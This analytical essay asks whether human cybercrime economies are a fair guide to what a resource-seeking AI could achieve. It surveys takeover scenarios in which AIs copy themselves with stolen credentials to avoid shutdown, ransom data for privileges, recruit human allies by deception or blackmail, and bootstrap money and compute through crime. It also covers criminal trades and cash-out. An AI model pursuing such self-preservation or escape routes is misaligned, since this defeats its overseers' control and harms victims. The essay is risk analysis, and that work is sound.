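# Disanalogies between human cybercriminal enterprises and a resource-seeking AI

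## Cybercrime as a business, and why arguments about AI takeover cite it

Cybercrime is crime committed through computers and networks, and much of it is a form of commerce. Cybercriminals break into machines or deceive people online, turn what they get into money, and divide the work among suppliers, contractors and partners. A cybercriminal enterprise is a group that does this and is organized roughly like a business. Starting one requires no license or premises, and a newcomer can rent most of the equipment.

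People who worry about AI takeover cite cybercrime because it takes little money to start. An AI that escaped its developers' control would begin with few possessions and, presumably, an internet connection, and criminals have made fortunes from roughly that position. The argument is that a capable AI could do the same and keep going until its money and computing power gave it real influence over the world. The strength of this argument depends on how closely an AI's situation would resemble a criminal's.

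### How the trade works

Ransomware gangs get into an organization's network, encrypt its files and demand payment for the key. Payment fraud by email, which the police call business email compromise, takes less technical skill. A fraudster poses as a supplier or a senior manager and talks an employee into sending money to the wrong account. A botnet is a large set of hijacked computers controlled by one operator, who uses them or rents them out. Cryptocurrency thieves break into exchanges or private wallets and move the coins to their own addresses.

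Business email compromise is the least technical of these trades, but a very large one. IC3, the FBI's center for complaints about internet crime, put reported losses from it in 2025 at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud. According to CyberScoop, the same year's report put ransomware losses at $32.3 million. The ransomware figure is a poor measure of what the gangs took, because a company that quietly pays a ransom has good reason not to tell the FBI.

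All four trades go through the same steps. The criminals first gain access to a network, a mailbox, a wallet or a few hundred thousand home computers. The next step is extraction, in which they demand a ransom, divert a payment, steal coins or rent out the botnet. Then comes cash-out, which turns the proceeds into funds they can spend in the legal economy and is often the difficult part. The money in business email compromise moves mostly by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop, so the fraudster needs a bank account to receive it. The account often belongs to a money mule, a person who receives and passes on criminal funds through their own account. A cryptocurrency thief has something close to money immediately, but few people would accept stolen coins as payment for a house. After everyone has taken a share, the criminals spend what remains on themselves or put it back into the business.

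Hardly anyone needs to do all of this alone. A 2015 survey of research on the underground economy by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, distinguishes profit centers, which bring in money from victims, from support centers, which sell other criminals what they need. In one example, a spammer who advertises imitation handbags on Twitter buys fake accounts from a wholesaler, who has already paid others for internet connections, phone numbers and CAPTCHA solving. Separate firms supply the web address and the hosting. An affiliate program takes the order, charges the customer's card, arranges delivery from the factory and pays the spammer a commission. Early spammers had to own every part of this operation, including the warehouse. Affiliate programs sign up hundreds or thousands of sellers, many of whom may never sell anything, but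 the programs lose little money on them because they pay only on sales.

This market lets criminals start small. *Crime is boring*, a study of cybercrime economies, describes how someone with a little seed capital and one workable idea can buy the rest, increasingly by subscription. In 2018 van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues also wrote that outsourcing lowers the barriers to entry for aspiring criminals, though they cautioned that the evidence came from particular cases and that researchers understood the overall phenomenon much less well. Thomas and colleagues stress, however, that a scheme built from bought parts can collapse when the police or a bank knocks out one supplier.

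In this report, "the criminal record" means what is known about cybercriminals' successes and failures, not one person's convictions. Arguments about AI takeover draw on this record, sometimes openly but more often by assuming that cybercriminals' methods work.

### An AI in the criminal's place

A resource-seeking AI is one that acts outside its developers' control to gain money, computing power or influence. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which asks how outsiders might detect a loss of control, calls such a system a "power-seeking agent" and describes how a loss of control might begin. In its scenario, an AI working inside a large laboratory recognizes that it may be modified or shut down after its next evaluation. Over several weeks, it obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate and uses stolen credentials to copy itself to outside machines. It then pays for more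 computing power with money it earns honestly, by collecting the rewards that software companies offer for reports of security flaws.

Growing this way from almost no assets, using each gain to obtain the next, is called bootstrapping. In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built a threat model around it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the AI in this threat model makes money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and uses it to obtain more computing power. It can then run more copies of itself, each a running instance of the model, and those copies can earn money too.

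An AI may not need every step that a criminal takes. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that for an AI, acquiring cryptocurrency is practically the same as acquiring resources, because coins are easy to swap for goods and services. An AI that can pay for its servers in coins has less need to convert them to cash than a thief who wants to buy a house. It might even demand resources directly instead of money. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) contains a test scenario in which a model with very little computing power manages a valuable archive. The risky behavior for testers to watch for is that the model encrypts the archive, deletes the original and leaves a ransom note asking for wider system privileges and access to better AI services. This is a prediction, and the scenario includes no actual case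 of a model doing it.

Copying, on the other hand, has already happened in the laboratory. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests in which publicly available models hacked into computers and copied themselves onto them. According to the paper, a rogue frontier model would have a harder time. It would first have to steal or recreate its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and it might then need specialized infrastructure and far more hardware than the models in the tests.

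### Three takeover scenarios

Holden Karnofsky made the case at length in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes. He asked what AIs no cleverer than people could do through sheer numbers if for some reason they all wanted to overthrow humanity, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence that outwits everyone. He assumed that training the first human-level AI takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 per second. With as much computing power as the training took, the developer could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and run more copies of themselves.

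People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky's answer is the "AI headquarters", property where the AIs can operate machines and factories without fear of shutdown. Human allies would acquire it for them. The AIs might win these allies over by deception, blackmail, or sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. Because the property would officially belong to a human, the authorities could find it very hard to notice anything wrong. Alternatively, the AIs might exploit security holes in the servers of the company that runs them, appear to do useful work, and quietly send money to outside bank accounts.

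Break-ins, blackmail and front men are familiar criminal methods, but the AIs in this story start from a position nothing like a criminal's, since the hundreds of millions of copies exist only because a company chose to run them. Bootstrapping in the strict sense appears in the essay's appendix, where Karnofsky imagines a more cautious world that gives human-level AI only a tiny portion of the available computing power. There a single AI hacks into enough servers to run a few copies, recruits a few people, starts making money and acquires more server space. To an outsider, this might look like some people renting machines for quantitative trading. Karnofsky describes such a world with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Crime gets the AI started, and the large sums come later, from trading and research. Karnofsky calls the appendix speculative,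 and his evidence for the criminal part is thin. It consists of a list of security breaches, some quotations about the state of cybersecurity, and his general impression that reasonably competent people can find plenty of security holes.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, is mainly about how states should deter one another from reckless AI projects. A passage on AI agents that an individual has let loose cites the example of North Korea, which has taken billions through intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. According to the paper, a sufficiently advanced AI might copy these tactics and improve on them. It could spread copies of itself across scattered data centers, put the new funds into more ambitious projects, and spy on private communications to blackmail its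 opponents.

North Korea's hackers are a good example in one respect, because they work for an organization with its own plans for the money. But they are a strange example of growth from nothing. They had the backing of a state with territory and an army before they stole anything, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not say what an AI would use in place of a state. The comparison takes up one paragraph, so it is better read as a suggestion than as an estimate.

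A vignette from 2023 imagines an AI model of around 2030 with superhuman hacking skills. A curious user tells it to collect all the information it can find in physics and leaves it running for several weeks. Collecting information becomes an overriding drive. More computers would speed up the work, so the model breaks into enough of them to run thousands of copies of itself, which together can do about fifty years' worth of thinking in a week. Since humans will sooner or later notice and try to shut it down, the model attacks power grids and communication networks before they can.

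The vignette's author compared the hardware the AI would need with what criminals have controlled. Running 2,500 copies at human speed would take about 10^18 operations per second on data-center chips. Hijacked home computers are far less efficient, because most are too small to hold even one copy and would have to pass data back and forth. Engineers whom the author consulted expected a thousandfold loss, which raises the requirement to 10^21. Smominru, a real botnet that mined cryptocurrency on its victims' machines, had about 3 × 10^16, less than one thirty-thousandth of that. Even with the better chips that the author expected in home computers by 2030, a botnet of ten million machines would have only about a tenth of the computing power needed. A raid on a smaller data center looked more plausible, since in 2023 about 30 percent of the chips at one specialist cloud company would have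 been enough. The numerical comparison with the criminal record thus counted against part of the takeover story. The author estimated a 3 to 20 percent chance that something like this scenario is possible, given an AI that capable.

### Tyler's reply

The most direct objection to these arguments predates all three scenarios. It appeared in the comments under the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (April 2012), a debate about the safety of advanced AI between Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, and Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University. Tim Tyler wrote that some criminals escape from prison and do some damage, but tend not to build empires and challenge large corporations or governments. Another commenter objected that no criminal so far had been superhumanly intelligent and able to improve itself. Tyler answered that society improves itself faster than its components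 do, and that governments break up or restrict any component that grows too powerful.

The other commenter replied that in revolutions, part of a society does overthrow the government. Tyler suggested looking at how revolutions have fared in large, powerful democracies. The commenter also asked whether an AI could recruit human allies and give them powerful tools. Tyler thought people with powerful tools were the thing to fear, and that talk of superintelligent criminals distracted from them.

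The claim about growth is the weaker half of Tyler's reply. Parts of a society often outgrow the whole, as successful companies do for years. Suppose an AI has an income of $1 million a year in a world economy of $100 trillion. If its income doubles every year while the economy grows by 3 percent, the AI catches up in about 28 years. This is arithmetically possible, but in practice the AI might run out of things to steal or sell, or somebody might notice it, especially since its income would pass $1 billion a year after ten years.

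Tyler's point about fencing-in is stronger, at least for people. Governments have long experience containing human criminals but none containing a resource-seeking AI at large. The record of human cybercrime could set a lower bound on what such an AI could do, an upper bound, or no bound at all. Which of these holds depends on how human criminals and the AI compare in their aims, labor, trust in one another, identities and exposure to punishment.

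## What would make the criminal record a lower bound or an upper bound

People who fear an AI takeover tend to treat the criminal record as a lower bound on the success an AI could achieve, while people who doubt that a takeover could happen treat it as an upper bound. Both arguments rely on a premise that their users seldom state.

### The lower-bound argument

The argument for a lower bound has two premises and a conclusion:

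1. People with few assets achieved X online.
2. An AI has at least the abilities that those people used.
3. So an AI could achieve at least X.

X can be a sum of money, a number of hijacked computers or anything else that criminals have achieved. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay on how AI could be dangerous without science-fiction technology, uses nearly this form of argument. It lists well-known attacks. In 2021 a meat company paid a ransom of $11 million and a pipeline operator paid $5 million, and one ransomware firm had revenues of close to $100 million. The essay concludes that a general AI could very plausibly get resources by holding computer systems hostage or taking them over. It assumes the AI can manipulate people only as well as the best human con artist, so the conclusion doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion. But the list also includes Stuxnet, the program that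 wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, and hardly anyone thinks that people with few assets built it.

The premise about ability has become easier to defend. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) says that most current AI systems can carry out cyberattacks automatically, though they do better when a skilled attacker uses them. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes AI agents as significantly weaker at tasks that require strategic judgment, stealth or predicting an adversary's actions. Newer models may well close that gap.

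Even then the conclusion would not follow, because criminals did not succeed by ability alone. A fraudster with "few assets" may have no money, but he still has a bank account, a passport, a face to show on a video call, and perhaps a cousin who will lend his name to a company. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the AI matches the criminals in every input that mattered to X, or has a working substitute.

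Nintil accepts part of this. It points out that a small data center in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, however intelligent the AI inside it. An AI becomes dangerous where it can rent computing power more or less anonymously and where people deal with one another through screens. These conditions describe the AI's surroundings, but the AI also needs some standing in them, such as the ability to hold an account or sign a lease.

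Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview. Shulman had just said that an AI could get quite a lot of money through theft, as North Korea has, and hire people with it. He called North Korea's cyber capabilities "puny" next to those of the United States or China. Patel replied that somebody has to open the bank account in person, and asked how the AI would arrange all the employment contracts. Shulman answered that an AI can contact people electronically and hire them, criminals included, under false appearances. The people it hired would supply the bodies and names that the AI lacks. This may be right, but the North Korean example can't support it, because North Korea's hackers always had bodies and names.

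X also usually comes from the most successful gangs, so an AI that only matched the typical criminal would fall short of it.

### The upper-bound argument

The argument for an upper bound starts from what criminals have failed to do:

1. Many able and motivated people have tried to get rich and powerful through cybercrime, over several decades.
2. None of them went from crime to dominance.
3. So something stands in the way that an AI could not remove either.

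Tyler's remark that criminals tend not to build empires was an informal version of this. The best recent support comes from Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), who study the criminal economy. Their paper, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, calls scenarios in which an AI breaks loose and seizes money and computers "effectively science fiction". It also explains why criminal businesses grow slowly, using a framework from Anderson, Clayton and colleagues' *Silicon den*, which treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. In this framework, a new kind of crime needs certain conditions to get started, and its inventors must overcome barriers to entry. They then look for a way to expand and run into bottlenecks. If defenders are absent or ineffective, the business grows until something else stops it, such as competition for the same resources.

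Money is one of the bottlenecks. On Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, the framework's inventors write that a malware gang is like a technology startup that can't raise venture capital or sell shares to the public, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits.

Whether the criminal record is a lower or an upper bound depends partly on how able the people who tried were. In *A “sophisticated attack”?*, Collier and Clayton (2022) observe that victims and officials describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated because it suits them to, when most of the attacks are run-of-the-mill. If so, the record contains fewer attempts by very able people than the news suggests. But Lusthaus (2025), a sociologist who studies cybercriminals, describes DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind two of the best-known ransomware attacks of 2021, as highly professional and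 organized. Some capable people have certainly tried to get rich. It is less clear that any of them tried for dominance, and a gang leader who retired rich without seeking it should not be counted as having failed to achieve it.

If criminals stopped where they did because they lacked something, their record is an upper bound for an AI only if the AI would lack it too. Some of the obstacles that Hughes and colleagues describe would not hold back an AI, but others might. They write that the criminal underground has little money, skill or equipment for research, and so rarely invents anything technically new. They also say that a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses is the difficulty of automating the "boring" work of administration, cash-out and customer management. An AI with thousands of copies would have plenty of research skill and clerical labor, but it would not automatically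 have outside investors, or be free of the police and of rivals who want the same infected machines. It is unclear whether cash-out would hold back an AI, because it involves a lot of clerical work but also requires accounts in somebody's name.

So the paper that best supports an upper bound also describes obstacles that an AI might remove. Its main empirical finding is about people using AI as a tool. It drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found little evidence that AI tools had so far disrupted cybercrime. The study left out states and serious organized crime, and its finding may soon be out of date. In July 2026, researchers told Axios that the barriers to criminals' use of AI were starting to fall, partly because models that anyone can download were catching up with the leading ones (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*,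 2026).

The dispute over obstacles comes from a disagreement about whether intelligence or other people's cooperation is scarce. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* summarizes the standard argument for AI risk, in which AI systems gain power and resources more easily than people do because they are far more intelligent, and then lists gaps in it. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* rejects the standard argument more bluntly, claiming that plans that look smart on paper fail once other people are involved. If that is true, criminals ran short of other people's cooperation, and more intelligence would help an AI only so far as it helped to win people over. It probably would help somewhat, since good negotiators and con artists get more cooperation than bad ones.

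### Takings and power

The criminal record can be a lower or upper bound only on a specified quantity. That quantity could be the takings of one group, the combined takings of all groups, or power over people and territory.

The lower-bound argument works best for the takings of a single group. If a ransomware group made close to $100 million, and an AI matched it in every input that mattered, then that amount is a fair lower bound for the AI.

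This does not extend to the combined takings of all groups. Suppose a hundred gangs take $10 million a year each. An AI that is as good as one gang can expect $10 million, not the $1 billion that the gangs take together. Running a hundred copies of the gang might not bring in $1 billion either, because the copies would compete with each other and the existing gangs for the same victims. Hughes and colleagues expect that wider automation would set off immediate competition for infected machines, servers and customers. But the $1 billion is not an upper bound, since it depends on which victims were worth attacking at the price of human labor.

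A record of large thefts sets no lower bound on power. Shulman told Patel that nobody will build a nation-scale military by stealing tens of billions of dollars. In his account, stolen money pays for quiet, illegal steps toward something else. The absence of criminal empires likewise sets no upper bound on theft, because a gang could steal a hundred times more than any gang before it and still govern nobody. One can consistently believe that an AI could make at least as much as a ransomware gang and that it could not turn the money into control of a country.

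Some takeover scenarios avoid the criminal route. Shulman, like Karnofsky, stressed one in which the AIs quietly take over the servers they already run on. Criminals' thefts and their failure to build empires are both weak evidence for or against that scenario.

### When a difference matters

An AI and a criminal differ in many ways, and listing the differences settles little without knowing which ones matter. Philosophers of analogy have tried to work that out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument by analogy infers from known similarities between a source (here, the criminals) and a target (here, the AI) that a further feature of the source will also hold for the target.

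John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between two things the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, built on his terms in the 1960s. The positive analogy between criminals and a resource-seeking AI includes working over the internet and having to turn access into something they can use. The negative analogy includes the AI's ability to run many copies and its lack of a legal name. The neutral analogy covers features of criminals that the AI may or may not share. For example, criminals sometimes build a reputation with their suppliers over years, and nobody knows whether an AI could.

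A difference between two cases can strengthen an inference from one to the other if it removes a hindrance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, which counters David Hume's view that every departure from similarity weakens an analogy in proportion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and therefore less like Antarctica, but the case for life there at that time is stronger because cold makes life harder.

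Under Hesse's own test, an analogy is acceptable only if the source's essential properties and causal relations are not among its known differences from the target. Physicists once modeled heat as a fluid, for instance, and on Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. But which properties count as essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Paul Bartha, in a 2010 account, therefore starts with the conclusion. He requires a clear connection, within the source, between the known similarities and the feature to be inferred. He also requires that there be no critical disanalogy, meaning that nothing this connection depends on is known to be missing from the target.

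Bartha's account requires an explanation of how the criminals made their money before anyone compares them with an AI. Business email compromise, for example, needs a bank account to receive the money. If an AI has no account and can't borrow one, we can't infer from the criminals' success that the AI would succeed, however well it writes. The lack of an account matters little if the AI steals cryptocurrency and pays for its servers with it. A single verdict on the analogy with cybercriminals would therefore be a mistake.

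Cheap labor is a difference that supports treating the criminal record as a lower bound. When a skilled person has to find each security flaw, software with few users isn't worth attacking. Language models can already find simple flaws in such software, and *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) predicts that the cost will fall far enough that attacks on it could soon be profitable. An AI with cheap labor could then profit from victims whom criminals left alone.

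The effects are reversed for the upper-bound argument. An AI's cheap labor weakens that argument, since labor costs may have kept criminal enterprises small, while its lack of a legal name strengthens it, since criminals relied on having one.

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky also asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. In some ways they resemble a resource-seeking AI more closely than criminals do, because they have no bodies on Earth, no passports and no relatives with bank accounts. But nobody has ever observed such a population, so there is no record from which to derive a lower or upper bound.

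### Labor and identities: a worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether plentiful inputs can substitute for scarce ones. L is the labor available to a criminal business, and I is its access to identities, meaning the names and accounts it can use to receive money and sign contracts. For a human gang, both are set at 1, so that its output Y is also 1. An AI in the gang's place has 10,000 times the labor and a tenth of the access to identities.

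If labor (L) can partly replace identities (I), a simple formula for output is Y = √(L·I). The AI's output is then √(10,000 × 0.1) = √1,000, or about 32 times the gang's. If labor can't replace identities at all, the scarcer input limits output, so Y = min(L, I) = 0.1. The AI then produces a tenth of what the gang did, and most of its labor goes unused.

Two other formulas fill in the range:

| How well labor replaces identities | Formula for Y | AI's output (gang = 1) |
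|---|---|---|
| Completely | (L + I) / 2 | about 5,000 |
| Partly | √(L·I) | about 32 |
| Poorly | 2 / (1/L + 1/I) | about 0.2 |
| Not at all | min(L, I) | 0.1 |

With poor replacement, even unlimited labor would not raise output above 0.2. More copies stop helping beyond a certain point, so multiplying the number of copies by a criminal's income gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of many thousands. With partial replacement, the AI comes out ahead as long as labor has more than a fifth of the weight. The square root gives labor and identities equal weight. If labor had exactly a fifth, so that Y = L^0.2 × I^0.8, the AI would do only as well as the gang.

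The most accurate formula probably depends on what the AI is trying to get. For computing power, labor may replace identities fairly well. Cold Takes notes that a customer can usually rent server time without showing up in person, so an AI might get by with impersonation. It might also hijack machines instead of renting them. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* describes work, released in June 2026, on a self-spreading program that ran on publicly accessible AI models. In a closed laboratory network, the program adapted its strategy to each device and could hijack the devices' computing power. An AI that takes machines this way doesn't need an account with the company that owns them, but it does need machines powerful enough to run it.

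Replacement looks harder when the AI needs physical products or large organizations. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky by a self-described non-specialist, asks what a manager at a commodity trading firm would do with a million new staff. Somebody would have to write job descriptions and set up a hierarchy. A new medicine or machine would still need prototypes, components, trials, regulatory approval and a sales effort, and some of that work takes time and human contact no matter how many researchers are available. The reply allows that scientific research may divide easily among many workers, and that more capable AIs could manage the rest. Better management would make the extra labor more useful, but the AI would still need factories and licenses.

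## What the money is for: private consumption or reinvestment

Suppose a gang and a resource-seeking AI each make a profit of $1 million this year. People who compare the two usually assume that the gang's members will spend most of their profit on living well and slow down or quit once they have enough. They expect the AI, which has no use for luxuries, to put nearly all of its profit back into growth. Over ten years, a difference in the reinvestment rate (the share of profit put back into growth) could matter more than a difference in skill.

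### How criminals spend their takings

The best data come from the Netherlands, where researchers can read closed police investigations, including wiretaps, seized bookkeeping and informers' reports. *Profitability, Power, or Proximity?* (Kruisbergen, Kleemans and Kouwenberg, 2014) covers 150 such cases from 1996 to 2011, involving crimes from drug trafficking and human smuggling to fraud. The researchers found 1,196 houses, companies and other legal investments in 124 of the cases, with a median of five per case. They asked whether the purchases were best explained by profit, power or "proximity", meaning that offenders buy what is familiar and close to home.

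Offenders mostly invested close to home. Outside the fraud and money-laundering cases, about 45 percent of the real estate was residential, and most of the companies were shops, wholesalers, bars, restaurants, transport firms or brothels. Few offenders held listed shares or bonds. Some owned enough property in a small town or neighborhood that local planners had to take them into account, but none had bought influence at the national level. In three cases, established businessmen with no criminal record moved into crime, using their positions to run a large fraud or laundering scheme.

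Some of these purchases were reinvestment, although buying a house or a bar seems to fit the usual assumption that offenders want a comfortable life. The files contained signs that offenders used 53 percent of the companies for crime, for example as cover for shipments or to launder cash. The study left out personal consumption and money that went straight back into crime, so nobody can calculate a reinvestment rate from it.

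Kruisbergen and colleagues also discuss the crime researcher R. T. Naylor's explanation of why criminals might save little. The police can close an illegal business at any time, and a partner can cheat, so it makes sense to spend the money while it is there. The Dutch files contain many examples of extravagant spending, though some offenders earned enough to invest as well. In some groups each member took his own share and there was no common business capital, so the group itself had nothing to reinvest.

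Cybercriminals seem to spend in much the same way. In *Money talks*, Kruisbergen, Leukfeldt and colleagues (2019) studied 30 newer Dutch cases, seven of which involved cybercrime or relied heavily on information technology. They found no major differences from traditional crime in what offenders consumed or invested in. One group that used malware to manipulate online bank payments spent more than €200,000 on luxury boats, while some offenders in the 30 cases seemed to have trouble making a living. But seven cases are very few, and they involved people the Dutch police caught. Many cybercriminals live abroad, where prosecution is harder, and those who are never caught may handle money differently.

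### Retirements that did not last

The best-known example of criminals who had earned enough is GandCrab, a ransomware group that supplied its software to other hackers for a share of the ransoms. On May 31, 2019, after operating for about 15 months, it announced a "well-deserved retirement". Its farewell post, which Krebs on Security (2019) quoted, said that the group's partners had earned over $2 billion in a year, and that the group itself had earned over $150 million and invested it in legal businesses.

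These are boasts, and the claim of $2 billion in a year looks doubtful. The post put the project's average weekly income at $2.5 million, or $130 million a year, which roughly fits the group's own share. But the group had earlier reported ransoms of just over $1 million for all of July 2018, and reaching $2 billion in a year would take about 160 times that in an average month.

The retirement is also doubtful. The ransomware group REvil appeared at about the same time, and its front man deposited $1 million at a crime forum to show that he was serious. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the German police now say that the same man, a 31-year-old Russian, headed both GandCrab and REvil. BleepingComputer's *German authorities identify REvil and GangCrab ransomware bosses* instead reports that GandCrab's leader retired and his former operators and affiliates formed REvil. In both accounts,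 much of the business continued.

REvil also reinvested. *The Ransomware Hunting Team*, a book by Renee Dudley and Daniel Golden quoted in Krebs on Security, describes how gangs of this period used their enormous ransoms to hire more specialists. Better software led to more and larger payments, which paid for further improvements. People expect this kind of compounding from an AI, but human criminals who also wanted money for themselves did it.

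In Smilyanets's interview *I scrounged through the trash heaps ... now I'm a millionaire*, REvil's front man is asked how much money would be enough to make him quit, and he answers that for him there is no ceiling. He says one affiliate retired on $50 million and was back four months later. About 30 percent of departing affiliates, he says, leave because they have earned enough, but they always come back sooner or later. Nobody has verified these claims, and he recruits affiliates, so he has a reason to say that they return. He also says that the group once had some contact with politics and only lost by it, which suggests that he did not want the money for political power.

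Other cases are similar. The World's *What makes a hacker tick?* (2023) describes a hacker called Bassterlord who announced his retirement, though most security researchers considered the announcement misleading. An anonymous ransomware contractor in Flashpoint's *A Different Mindset and Approach* says he has earned enough never to work again. He sleeps four or five hours a night and is always afraid. Yet he still takes jobs, and wonders how he could give up such pay in a country with little demand for people like him.

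All these stories concern people who stayed in public view. Someone who took $5 million and quietly opened a hotel would give no interviews, so there are probably more real retirements than anyone has counted. I put little weight on the idea that criminals reliably stop at some level of comfort, but there is much better evidence that they take a good deal of money out of the business.

### What the reinvestment rate does to growth

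If an actor earns a yearly return r on its capital and reinvests a share s of the profit, its capital grows by a factor of 1 + r·s each year. Suppose, for illustration, that a gang and an AI start with the same capital and both earn a return of 50 percent. If the gang spends 80 percent of its profit, its capital grows by 10 percent a year, or about 2.6-fold in ten years. If the AI spends only 5 percent, its capital grows by 47.5 percent a year, or about 49-fold, which leaves it with about 19 times as much capital as the gang.

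A constant return is a generous assumption for a business that grows 49-fold, because a criminal who robs the easiest and richest victims first is left with worse ones. The table compares a constant return with two falling returns.

| What happens to the return | Gang after ten years (spends 80%) | AI after ten years (spends 5%) | AI's size relative to the gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 50% | 2.6 | 49 | 19 times |
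| It halves whenever capital quadruples | 2.2 | 10.5 | 4.7 times |
| Extra capital earns nothing | 2.0 | 5.75 | 2.9 times |

In the last row, each actor earns half its starting capital every year, however much it saves. The AI could then never become more than 4.75 times as large as the gang.

The return matters as much as thrift, because the formula uses only the product of r and s. A gang that spends 80 percent of its profit can keep up with the thrifty AI if its return is about 238 percent instead of 50 percent. Successful ransomware groups may have done far better than that. If GandCrab's founders started with $1 million, which is probably too high a guess, and made $150 million in a year, their return was 15,000 percent. A high reinvestment rate helps only an actor that can find productive investments. The founders could not have put the whole $150 million into more ransomware at a similar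 return, so spending it on themselves or on legal businesses may have slowed their growth only a little.

Private gangs also face limits unrelated to their tastes, such as the length of a founder's working life and the lack of bank credit.

### Thieves with a larger purpose

North Korea steals on a larger scale than any private gang has, and its leaders want the money for more than personal luxuries. In October 2026, a North Korean hacking group known as TraderTraitor took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. That equals 22 percent of the country's 2025 gross domestic product, according to *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026). TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the total stolen since 2017 at $12.8 billion in 100 incidents, with $7.4 billion of it in 2026.

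According to Newsday, a sanctions-monitoring group of the United States and ten allies concluded that North Korea's thefts finance nuclear weapons research. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* adds that North Korean officials have used stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, in deals for military equipment and for copper, which is used in munitions. Some money presumably goes back into hacking as well. Lee describes a reported program that selects students with a talent for mathematics and science and trains them in cyberwarfare for three to five years.

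But the takings do not seem to come from steady compounding. TRM's figure for 2026, which runs to late October, is only about $1 billion without Binance, compared with the $1.2 billion that the sanctions monitors counted for 2024. Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total, so a year's takings depend mostly on whether one very large break-in succeeds.

North Korea also shows that an actor can have large ambitions and still reinvest little. A missile earns no income, so the growth formula counts it as spending, just like a villa. Missiles may still make sense for a government that wants to survive. An AI might likewise spend heavily on making itself hard to shut down, which would slow its growth, at least at first.

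The thefts have given North Korea billions of dollars. Adam Farrar of Bloomberg Economics told Lee that this money, together with closer ties to Moscow and Beijing, leaves Kim Jong-un with less reason to compromise on nuclear weapons. According to an estimate in the same article, supporting Russia's war in Ukraine has brought in $22 billion since 2022, far more than all the cryptocurrency thefts since 2017.

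After the Binance theft, the companies that issue some of the stolen coins and the council that oversees one of the networks froze nearly $2.7 billion. The Justice Department then got court authorization to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of it, according to *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). By TRM's count, the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets with no issuer to freeze them. The freezes cost North Korea a large part of its takings but left it with more than it had stolen in all of 2024.

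Insurgents have funded themselves through crime too. The FARC in Colombia got much of its income from the cocaine trade and kidnapping, and Islamic State sold oil and extorted money from people under its rule. Both spent heavily on fighters and weapons and controlled territory for years, which no private cybercrime gang has done. But the FARC never took the capital, and it disarmed after a 2016 peace agreement. Islamic State had lost the last of its territory in Iraq and Syria by 2019.

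North Korea and insurgent groups resemble a resource-seeking AI more than private gangs do in their aims, but less in their means. North Korea was already a state when it began using hackers, and insurgents turned money into power through people who were willing to fight. An AI that started with nothing would have the starting position of a small gang and the ambitions of a state. Insurgents come closest to that combination, but even a small insurgency has human members from the start, which such an AI would lack.

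### Would an AI reinvest nearly everything?

The usual argument that an AI would seek resources comes from Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They argued that whatever an intelligent agent ultimately wants, it will be helped by staying in existence, improving its own abilities and acquiring resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses the example of an agent that cares only about calculating digits of pi. The agent would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, because pi has no last digit and more resources would let it calculate more of them.

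In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad says that the argument conflates several claims: that resources are useful for many goals, that agents would pursue them, and that agents would pursue them so far that humanity permanently lost control. Money would serve many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI with several values might similarly stop once it had a certain sum, or refuse to steal.

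This objection is weaker against a resource-seeking AI than against AI in general, because an AI that already acts outside its developers' control for gain is less constrained by scruples than Thorstad is. But an AI willing to acquire some resources this way will not necessarily keep acquiring more, so the objection still leaves open what share of its gains it would reinvest.

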